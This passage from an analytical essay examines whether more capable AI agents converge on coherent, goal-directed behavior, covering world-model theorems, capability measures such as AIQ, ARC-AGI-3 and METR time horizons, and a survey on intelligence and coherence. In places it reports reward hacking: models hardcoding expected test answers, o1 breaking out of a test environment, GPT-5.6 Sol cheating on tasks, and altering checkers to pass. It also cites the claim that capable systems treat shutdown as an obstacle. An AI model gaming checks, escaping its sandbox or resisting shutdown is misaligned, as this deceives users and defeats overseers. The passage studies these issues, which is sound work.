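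Soares makes two further claims that his definition doesn't guarantee. He thinks an AI's targets will probably differ from those its makers intended, just as people came to want good food and admiring friends rather than as many descendants as possible. He also thinks a system that is good at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, offers some evidence for the first claim. It reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the general problem. The page also reports that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

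Both incidents show systems getting past obstacles, and the first also shows a mismatch between passing the tests and doing what users wanted. But each system was working on its current task, so neither incident shows a goal that lasts from one task to the next. To test for such a goal, an investigator could replace the original instruction with a conflicting one partway through a project and see whether the system still works toward the old target.

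## Whether a high score shows how an agent behaves or works

Selection arguments depend on how a system came about. A score close to the ideal is weaker evidence by itself, because it doesn't guarantee that the agent takes ideal actions or chooses them in an ideal way. A few theorems do draw conclusions about an agent from its good performance, but they need a stronger premise than a high total score.

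### A near-perfect score without one ideal action

Suppose an agent makes 100 choices, each between options worth 1.00, 0.99 and 0.90, and always takes the one worth 0.99. It gets 99 percent of the best possible score but never makes the same choice as the ideal agent. A weaker agent that always takes the option worth 0.90 gets 90 percent. The stronger agent falls short of the best possible score by only a tenth as much as the weaker one, but it matches the ideal agent's choices no more often.

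A high score does limit an agent's behavior when each mistake loses many points. If every departure from the best action loses at least g points, and the losses add up, an agent that has lost L points has departed from the ideal at most L/g times. In the example, g is 0.01, so an agent that has lost one point could have made the wrong choice all 100 times. If every wrong choice lost half a point, the same total loss would allow at most two. Inferring behavior from a score therefore requires knowing how much worse the alternatives are, which is a fact about the environment.

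### The lookup table

An agent may also take every action the ideal agent would take and still work differently. An extreme case is a version of Block's lookup table that stores the best action for every possible history. It does no planning, but it would get the same universal intelligence score as a planner that takes the same actions. Legg and Hutter accept this result.

With ten possible observations in each round, a table that stores a response to every history would need 10^20 entries just for histories of 20 rounds. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* acknowledges that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but notes that real models have limited memory. Stored responses will fail wherever good behavior can't be assembled from a fairly small number of them. This is a good reason to think that an agent computes some of its responses if it succeeds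 in far more situations than it could store. It might still compute them without comparing plans against a goal.

A commenter on *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* pointed out that a black hole steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, yet contains no world model or search process. The reply was that one such system could in principle refute the idea that steering requires that kind of structure, but that a counterexample might instead reveal a gap in the description of the problem. Revising the description is reasonable if the new version excludes black holes because of what they can't do, such as steer toward a different outcome on request. But if it excludes any system found to have no planner inside, the claim becomes true by definition.

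### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), the researcher John Wentworth proposed a program for replacing these intuitions with proofs. He wants theorems of the form "agents selected under this criterion have this property". According to *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, the property might be a world model, a general-purpose search process or a modular design. Which properties agents have should depend on the environment. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of representing the world as an array of pixels, which works well in Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything the player needs to know, but can be useless elsewhere.

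Coherence theorems fall short of what the program needs. Wentworth discusses a variant for agents with internal state, under which an agent may pursue several utility functions at once, accepting only strategies that can't be improved on one without doing worse on another. In *Selection Theorems* he notes that this result implies very little about world models or internal architecture. It also doesn't address selection directly, since it shows that other strategies are dominated but not that selection will remove them.

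### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, comes closer. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state in full, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other. This rules out permanent mistakes, such as the wrong choice between heaven and hell that can ruin AIXI.

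The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of steps, each of which the agent must complete now, next or eventually. The number of steps is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues then assume that the agent is competent. For every goal of depth n or less,

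P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds).

If δ is 0.1, for instance, the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as anything could. The agent is assumed only to respond in the same way to the same history and goal, not to obey any axioms of rationality.

From this they derive a world model, by which they mean an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state. The procedure works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door, and the true figure is 70 percent. The investigator gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

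- Press the red button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open at most k times.
- Press the green button, then pull the lever ten times and have the door open more than k times.

When k is 0, a competent agent presses green, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. The investigator raises k until the agent switches to red. The door has a 35 percent chance of opening at most six times and a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times, so a perfect agent switches when k reaches 7. The investigator subtracts 0.5 from 7, divides by the number of pulls, and estimates the probability at 0.65. With 100 pulls, the agent switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The investigator only needs to see which button the agent presses first, not the door itself.

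A worse agent gives a blurrier answer. If δ is 0.5, the agent in the ten-pull version might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. In general, if p is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal of a hundred pulls has a depth of 201. At that depth, with p at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the true value. If δ is 0.9, the same accuracy requires a depth of 1,801. An agent with a low success rate can therefore still need an accurate model, if it maintains that rate on very long goals.

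The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the lever opened the door once in a thousand pulls, an agent with δ at 0.1 and a depth of 201 could treat the door opening as impossible without violating the bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model for goals that it must achieve in its next step. It only has to know which action is best, and it doesn't need to know even that if all actions have the same effect.

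### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each of several experience levels, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and queried them with goals of different depths. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with the shallowest goals, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents with the deepest goals. Deeper goals helped the least experienced agents very little, because these agents had learned little that the procedure could recover.

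Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's premise for any useful δ. The procedure still worked because their average performance was good. This is encouraging for applying the idea to real systems, which tend to have uneven abilities.

But these agents had world models by design. Each estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with those estimates. The experiments therefore show that the procedure can extract a model from an agent that has one, even when the agent is unreliable. They don't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with one, so the support for that claim comes from the proof.

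### Changing the world instead of the goal

The theorem follows a related 2024 result by Richens and Everitt on low regret and causal models. Their agents face changes in the environment, whereas the 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and changes the goals. Yamin, Deka and colleagues report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) that Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the 2024 result to problems with a sequence of decisions.

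Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a heater and its warning light always come on together. An agent that can predict how its actions affect the pair can plan for any goal involving them without knowing which one controls the other. But if someone cuts the wire to the light, the agent needs that knowledge to predict whether the heater will still work. Different kinds of competence therefore require different knowledge, which a single scale of capability would hide.

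### Extensions and counterexamples from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions. It allows agents to choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the red and green buttons would be at least half as successful as the best agent on every such goal, yet an investigator could learn nothing from its choices. The paper also shows that the investigator can use goals with only two alternative sequences each, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to be competent at.

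Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. Oddly, the extended theorem holds even in an environment where every state looks the same, because the goals refer to the real states and an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know anything about the hidden states. The proof also assumes no penalty for delay, and Cifuentes warns that adding one might make the result false.

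Yamin and colleagues consider what an agent has to remember. Two buildings might look identical at a fork in the corridor, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. Nobody tells the agent which building it is in, so an agent that does well in both must arrive at the fork with different memories. How different they must be depends on how much a wrong turn lowers the score. Suppose the agent always reaches the fork and delay barely lowers its score. If a wrong turn lowers the score by 0.5 and the agent loses at most 0.01 overall, its memories in the two buildings must differ by at least 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a wrong turn lowers the score by only 0.01, the same performance doesn't guarantee any difference, as in the example with options worth 0.99 and 1.00. Yamin and colleagues also show how to recover local transition probabilities from memory, but there they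 assume that the value of actions for a set of test goals can already be predicted from the memory, which is much closer to the conclusion.

The most serious difficulty is with the demand for competence at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent whose next action depends only on the current state and the goal will violate any given δ once the goals are long enough. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that gets through a step 99 percent as often as the best agent is only about 37 percent as successful on a goal that repeats the step 100 times. Longer goals therefore don't guarantee an ever more accurate model, because the agent's δ may get worse as the goals get longer.

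Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a 625-state maze, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. So an agent can have an accurate model of the parts of the world it uses successfully and a completely wrong model of the rest.

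Their test needs the true probabilities, or good estimates of them from a simulator or past data. They prove that behavior alone isn't enough where an agent performs badly, because someone can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would count as good. Utility functions made to fit a creature's twitches have a similar problem.

An agent with just one reward function reveals still less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that its optimal policy carries n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions, assuming all environments are equally likely beforehand. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. An informal companion piece, *How much information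 does an optimal policy contain about ...*, says that this result is a long way from showing that the information has the structure of a world model.

### Why these theorems are not circular

The premise of the 2025 theorem refers to an ideal agent because it bounds regret. Richens and colleagues in effect start with scores close to the ideal on many separate goals and prove part of the mechanism claim from them. As with the 2024 result, this isn't circular, because an investigator can measure the performance first. Finding the exact regret requires knowing how often the best agent would succeed, but an investigator can safely use the raw success rate instead, because an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time must be at least 60 percent as good as the best.

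People could also reasonably doubt the conclusion. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior can emerge without explicit representations. The theorem counts against the strongest version of this view, that a general agent need not learn how its environment works.

Two older results are easy to confuse with this one. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as though it had beliefs and a utility function. But Richens and colleagues point out that beliefs and a utility function may also fit an agent that acts at random, so the fitted beliefs needn't match the real environment. The good regulator theorem of 1970 supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But the "model" in the theorem is only a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the rule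 could assign the same action to every state.

Richens and colleagues see a risk of circularity in some research that looks for world models inside neural networks. Researchers sometimes alter what seems to be a network's representation of the world and check that its behavior adapts. By the 2024 theorem, assuming that an agent adapts well to such changes amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. It would also be circular to assume that a real system has low regret and conclude that it contains a world model, but not to draw that conclusion from its measured performance.

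That measurement is demanding because the theorem requires a minimum level of success on each goal in a suitable set, whereas a benchmark usually reports an average over tasks. A high universal intelligence score doesn't meet this requirement either, because complicated environments have so little weight in it. Real environments may also change over time, have mostly hidden state or make the harm from a mistake permanent.

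Even when the premise holds, the theorem establishes a world model only in a weak sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the concept "loosely defined" and lists uses that range from predictive models to learned simulators. In the theorem, an agent contains a world model if its choices determine the transition probabilities. A lookup table that met the conditions would qualify, because an investigator could recover the same estimates from its choices about the red and green buttons. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

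### What a theorem about goals would have to show

Part of the mechanism claim is that capable agents have goals, and the theorems don't support this part. In the 2025 theorem, the investigator supplies the goals, and the agent has to be good at all of them.

Methods for inferring an agent's goal from its behavior don't fill this gap. They typically start by assuming that the agent is optimal for some reward, and Richens and colleagues note that they can fully identify the reward only from optimal behavior in several environments. A theorem that supported the claim would have to derive the goal from performance, in roughly this form:

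If an agent has regret of at most δ on every task in a set T, and its program is at most s bits long, then there is a utility function U in a class C for which the agent achieves at least (1 − ε) of the best possible expected utility in every environment in a set E.

For a convergence claim, ε would also have to shrink as δ does. The class C has to exclude functions made to fit the agent's behavior and functions that assign nearly every outcome the same value. The environments in E must go beyond the tasks in T, or the theorem would only restate the test results. If the tasks in T already reward the agent for maximizing U, the conclusion only extends the premise to new environments and doesn't explain where the goal came from. The limit on length excludes enormous lookup tables. Even with these conditions, the theorem would only be about behavior. To cover the mechanism as well, it would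 have to show that some part of the agent represents U, so that altering that part changes which outcomes the agent pursues.

Low regret on assigned goals isn't enough to prove that a capable agent has a goal of its own. Consider an agent that follows every instruction as well as possible, so it opens a door or keeps it shut depending on what it is told. It satisfies the premise of the 2025 theorem with δ at 0, but it doesn't favor the same state of the door under both instructions. Saying that its one fixed goal is to do as it is told adds nothing to the premise, because every perfect instruction follower has that goal by definition. The theorem would need a further premise, perhaps about how the agent was trained or what it does without instructions.

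## Which measures of capability are independent of the ideal agent

To test the convergence claim on real machines, we need a measure of capability that doesn't depend on how closely an agent resembles an ideal agent. Some researchers go further and favor defining intelligence itself without an ideal agent.

### How biologists answered a similar charge

Critics of natural selection have complained that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. If "the fittest" means "those that survive", the phrase means only that survivors survive.

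The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty replied in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979) by defining fitness separately from actual survival, which then counts as evidence of fitness. They define an organism's fitness as roughly its expected number of offspring, given its traits and its environment. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other goes on to have children, the twins were equally fit and the survivor was lucky.

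This reply wouldn't by itself make the convergence claim informative. The universal intelligence measure, Υ, also counts expected reward, not luck, and agents with a higher Υ are still closer to AIXI's score by definition. In the same way, "fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring" follows from Mills and Beatty's definition of fitness. The informative claims in biology are about which traits make an organism fit. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Darwin's Untimely Burial* (1976) that biologists can judge a trait as an engineer would. A shaggy coat is a good design for a cold climate, whether or not the animals that have one flourish. A biologist could measure how well two kinds of coat hold in heat, predict which animals will leave more descendants, and turn out to be wrong. Testing the convergence claim requires a measure of capability that is just as separate from resemblance to the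 ideal agent as the heat measurement is from the count of descendants.

### Four tests of independence

A measure of capability is independent in this sense if it passes four tests:

1. People can score agents on it without computing what the ideal agent would do.
2. An incoherent agent could in principle get a high score.
3. Its definition doesn't exclude effective goal pursuit.
4. It specifies whose goal counts as success.

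Chess illustrates why a capability measure should not score agents against the ideal action. An examiner could grade players by how often they choose the move a much stronger program recommends, or by how many games they win. If the examiner grades by agreement with the program, better players resemble it by definition, whereas if the examiner grades by wins, he or she has to look at the games to find out whether better players resemble the program.

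Coherence is the degree to which an agent's behavior fits the pursuit of one fixed utility function. If a measure of capability deducts points for incoherence, agents that score higher will look more coherent on average, even if ability and coherence are otherwise unrelated. A physics exam doesn't have this problem, because a student with circular preferences among fruit can still answer every question correctly.

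The condition about goal pursuit prevents the opposite bias. If a critic defined intelligence as readiness to abandon any goal, single-minded agents would be unintelligent and the convergence claim would be false, both by definition. A measure also has to specify a goal because the same behavior can succeed by one standard and fail by another, as with the parent who tries to lose the coin game.

Few measures of capability are completely independent of the ideal agent, because nearly every test has a perfect score and people can always imagine an ideal agent that gets it. A measure can still be useful if it leaves out the kind of resemblance to the ideal agent that the investigator wants to study.

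### Estimating Υ from random programs

Υ itself is uncomputable, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned it into a practical test. They generate random programs in a tiny programming language, treat each program as an environment and let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of rounds. The agent's score, which they call its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, is its average reward over the sample:

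AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here N is the number of sampled programs and V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that agent π collects in one run of program pᵢ. The formula needs no weights, because each additional bit of length already halves the chance of drawing a program. Legg and Veness discard programs that run for too long. They also run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

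Legg and Veness compared six agents. One acted at random, one tracked only the average reward of each action, three used versions of a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning, and one was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents' scores rose in that order, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

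Calculating an AIQ doesn't require working out AIXI's actions, and the sampled programs determine which outcomes count as success. But the AIQ estimates the same kind of weighted sum that AIXI maximizes, so any incoherence that reduces an agent's reward also lowers its score. The AIQ is therefore a practical measure, but it is not independent of the ideal agent. Legg and Veness judged it a success because the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, though they acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

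The results give some evidence about mechanisms, because MC-AIXI only approximates AIXI and could have scored worse than the other agents. Its score kept rising when Legg and Veness let it run more simulations before each action, so planning helped in these environments. Increasing the size of the world model it could learn seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point. But MC-AIXI was designed to imitate AIXI, so its success doesn't show that systems built in other ways would come to work like it.

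### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet rejects attempts to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale, such as Legg and Hutter's. He compares the mind to the body. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but no human body could cope with the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence has to be relative to some range of tasks, and he recommends the tasks that matter to people.

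Within that range, he measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing after one combines the system's starting state with the simplest program that fits the training data. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.2. If the first needs 0.3 units of experience, its priors and experience add up to 0.5, and the fraction in the formula is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If the second needs 0.55 units, the fraction is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. The first system is more intelligent on this measure, although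 both are equally skilled at the task.

Chollet illustrates generalization with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true". If −0.1 is also labeled "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point succeeds. Legg and Hutter's weights reward a preference for simple patterns, whereas Chollet gives credit for preparing for cases that the simplest pattern doesn't cover.

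An incoherent system could do well by Chollet's measure. The system starts afresh on every task, so it might pursue conflicting ends in different tasks without penalty. It also needs to reach only a sufficient level of skill, which Chollet considers more useful to measure than the best possible level. People assign the tasks their values, which he calls subjective. He assumes that the system tries to produce skillful programs and adds, "We do not attempt to model why".

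But Chollet's definition of experience relies on an ideal learner. He defines the information in a training step as the amount by which the system could reduce its uncertainty "if it were optimally intelligent". A system that wastes less information is therefore closer to an ideal learner by definition. His measure would be a poor way to test whether more capable systems learn more like AIXI, but it could help test whether they have more consistent goals. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because it depends on the shortest program that solves each task.

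The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The choice of measure affects how systems rank. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's benchmarks, systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

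### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's definition led to a series of benchmarks for AI systems. The latest, which the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, consists of unfamiliar games on a grid of colored cells. A model knows that its goal is to win, but it has to discover the rules and what counts as winning. On each level that it completes, its score is

(actions a person needs / actions the AI needs)²

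up to a cap. The number for people is roughly the median among testers who completed the level. Harder levels count for more in the total.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1 percent. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where a model can keep only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent in a setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In that setup, at its highest effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar gap in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better once it could retain its reasoning. Comparisons between models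 therefore need to use the same setup, or a difference in memory may look like a difference in ability.

ARC-AGI-3 is more independent of the ideal agent than a comparison with perfect play, because scoring a game doesn't require knowing the smallest possible number of actions. It still penalizes some incoherence. If people need 20 actions on a level and an agent takes 30 because it spends 10 going in a circle, its score drops from 100 to 44 percent. Preferences that play no part in the game, such as circular preferences among fruit, don't affect the score.

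The scoring also favors long deliberation, which is a feature of the ideal agent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent that takes twice as many actions as people keeps only a quarter of the credit, while its internal computation isn't counted. A system therefore gains by thinking for as long as it can before it moves. AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, is the extreme case. If systems with higher scores turn out to deliberate more, part of the explanation may be that the benchmark doesn't penalize deliberation.

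ARC Prize reports that Astra kept compact notes on the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its unfinished plans. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote its own planners and search programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols. This supports the part of the mechanism claim about world models and planning, because the score depends only on Astra's actions, not on whether it keeps notes or writes planners. But the designers chose games that they thought would require modeling and planning, and ARC Prize describes examples without counting how often weaker models do the same. The notes are also weak evidence about whether Astra has goals of its own, since it was told to win.

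People disagree about which ability ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives evidence against this from a game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with specially engineered instructions and tools. Since the model viewed the game through the same interface both times, the paper concludes that perception wasn't the obstacle. On another game, however, the same help made no difference. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that benchmarks of this kind may measure aptitude at one class of puzzles instead of general intelligence. If so, a link between ARC-AGI-3 scores and coherence would need support from other measures.

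### Whether limited resources belong in the definition

The AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence in 1995 as an agent's ability to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't count as intelligent on this definition. Wang's definition also doesn't require coherence. His reasoning system, NARS, tolerates contradictory beliefs because it lacks the resources to check each new belief against all the others.

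Legg and Hutter reply that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent is already subject to them and the definition needn't mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way to compute, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that people wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

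The rat is a good objection to definitions that divide achievement by resources, but Wang's definition doesn't. The vastly powerful computer is a harder case for him. He could answer that a machine with enough resources for every problem would not need intelligence, though many people would find that answer strange.

Resource limits are not superfluous to the convergence claim, because they change which agent is best. Suppose a contest gives an hour to answer 100 questions worth one point each. A method that always finds the right answer takes ten minutes per question, so it scores 6 points. A rule of thumb that takes half a minute per question and is right 70 percent of the time scores about 70. Without the time limit, the careful method would win. Systems that improve under a time limit could therefore move toward the rule of thumb and away from an agent that considers every possibility.

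Wang's definition gives a reason to expect capable machines to differ from AIXI, but an investigator can't use it to test that expectation, because it doesn't include a procedure for scoring systems or specify what counts as successful adaptation. Legg and Hutter's measure already accounts for one scarce resource, data, since an agent that learns from less of it collects more reward. They also regard efficient use of computing power as a central aim of AI research.

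### Profiles and indexes of many abilities

Other researchers base their measures on the abilities that psychologists test in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

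Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present a more detailed profile in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their group includes José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test. They rate each question on 18 scales for how much it demands of a model, such as in knowledge or attention. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

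Most such questions have an answer key, so scoring them doesn't require computing an ideal agent's actions, and a system with inconsistent preferences can get full marks. Individual questions can still test goal pursuit. The reasoning section of Hendrycks and colleagues' test includes some planning questions, which a study of whether more capable systems plan more should first remove from the score. This is easy with a profile because it scores each ability separately. A profile could also show more specific results, such as coherence rising with reasoning ability but not with knowledge.

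The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the results together, which lets it compare models that never took the same tests. It put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

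Unlike Υ, the index has no highest possible value, so "closer to the ideal agent" has no meaning on its scale. But the benchmarks behind it do have perfect scores, and a system's score on the index depends on what they reward. If Epoch AI adds more benchmarks made up of long projects, the index will depend more on persistence and planning. A single number also hides differences like the one between GPT-5's mathematics and its memory. The index is one of the better choices for a broad test of the convergence claim, if the investigator checks which benchmarks went into it.

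### Time horizons and whose goal counts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has the AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time people needed. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

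METR's time horizon is an obvious choice for testing Soares's claim that systems that are good at long tasks act more as if they want things. METR can measure it without knowing the best possible action at any point in a task. A system that switches goals halfway through a task will usually fail, so the measure penalizes some incoherence within a task, but not conflicting preferences in separate tasks.

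METR also reports an 80% horizon, and this higher threshold makes consistency count for more. Consider two imaginary systems:

| | Success on tasks of up to 4 hours | Success on tasks of 4 to 20 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 100% | 0% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Erratic system | 70% | 70% | 20 hours | None |

Leaving aside the exact shape of the curve, the erratic system has the longer 50% horizon, but it has no 80% horizon because it fails 30% of the time even on short tasks. If a researcher ranked systems by their 80% horizons and found that the more capable ones behaved more consistently, part of that result might come from the choice of threshold. The 50% horizon is therefore better for this purpose, though it isn't completely neutral, because a system that failed unpredictably on more than half of its attempts would do badly at either threshold.

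Cheating causes a larger problem. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust, but the scoring choice alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

Suppose someone sets a programming task because they want a working program, and an automatic checker decides whether the attempt passes. A system might pass by altering the checker instead of writing a working program. Someone who wants to know how much useful work the system can do could reasonably count this as a failure. But then a system that single-mindedly pursues a passing mark will look less capable, so the measure penalizes one effective form of goal pursuit. If altering the checker counts as a success, the measure rewards maximizing the recorded score by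 any available means, much as Υ rewards an agent for maximizing whatever reward the environment provides.

An investigator could calculate both horizons for every system and check whether resemblance to an ideal agent rises with each. If it rises only when cheating counts as success, more capable systems may be getting better at pursuing a passing mark from the checker but not the task author's goal. The investigator could also use tasks in which nobody has found a way to cheat, so that the author and the checker count the same results as successes.

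## Whether errors become more consistent as models improve

If the convergence claim is right, more intelligent agents should behave more coherently. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He observed that people are apparently the smartest creatures, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves, and he suspected that smarter machines would also behave incoherently. To test this, he asked some people to judge intelligence and others to judge coherence, then compared their judgments.

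### A survey of 60 entities

Fourteen people took part in the survey, one of them in two roles. All had a PhD or were working toward one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four subjects listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five subjects then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the subjects his hypothesis, and he gave each of them the entities in a different random order.

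The question about coherence was how well one could explain an entity's behavior as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well the behavior fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, whether they were living creatures, institutions or machine learning models.

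The question about intelligence included an instruction that subjects should, as far as possible, "not consider how effective the entity is at utilizing its intelligence". This keeps coherence out of the intelligence ranking, so an incoherent entity can rank highest. But it may also build in a negative correlation between intelligence and coherence. Sohl-Dickstein describes effectiveness as roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. Suppose two famous companies both have an effectiveness of 40. A company with a total capability of 50 must be applying 80 percent of it coherently, while one with a total capability of 80 must be applying only 50 percent. In any list of entities that are about equally effective, the smarter ones will be less coherent, even if this isn't true of entities in general.

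A commenter raised a similar problem about the institutions. People tend to list notable ones, and an institution can become notable by being clever or by being well organized. The list will therefore leave out many that are neither, and the two qualities will seem to trade off among those on it.

Another commenter suggested replacing "intelligence" in arguments about AI with intelligence multiplied by coherence, because developers want effective systems. On this view, the survey is about the wrong quantity. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90 percent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effectiveness of 50. Developers would prefer the second system, but they would also gain by making it more coherent.

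The subjects largely agreed about which entities were intelligent but differed widely in their coherence rankings. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the trend is strong enough to hold despite this disagreement, but he says the disagreement should make people suspicious about what the question measured. He also suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

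Some subjects may have counted anything with simple behavior as coherent. A commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree's behavior is easy to describe, but it won't pull the lever when it needs water. A rat's behavior is harder to describe, but a rat is a better example of something that pursues a goal. The wording also combines optimizing one simple thing with not undermining oneself, which are different. Someone with ten unrelated hobbies doesn't seem to be optimizing one simple thing, but they aren't necessarily undermining themselves, unlike someone who keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it.

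Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment. It is better evidence of how 11 scientists use the words "intelligent" and "coherent" than of how the 60 entities behave. He recommended replacing their judgments with objective measures. For machine learning models, he suggested checking whether performance holds up under small changes, such as a different random seed.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

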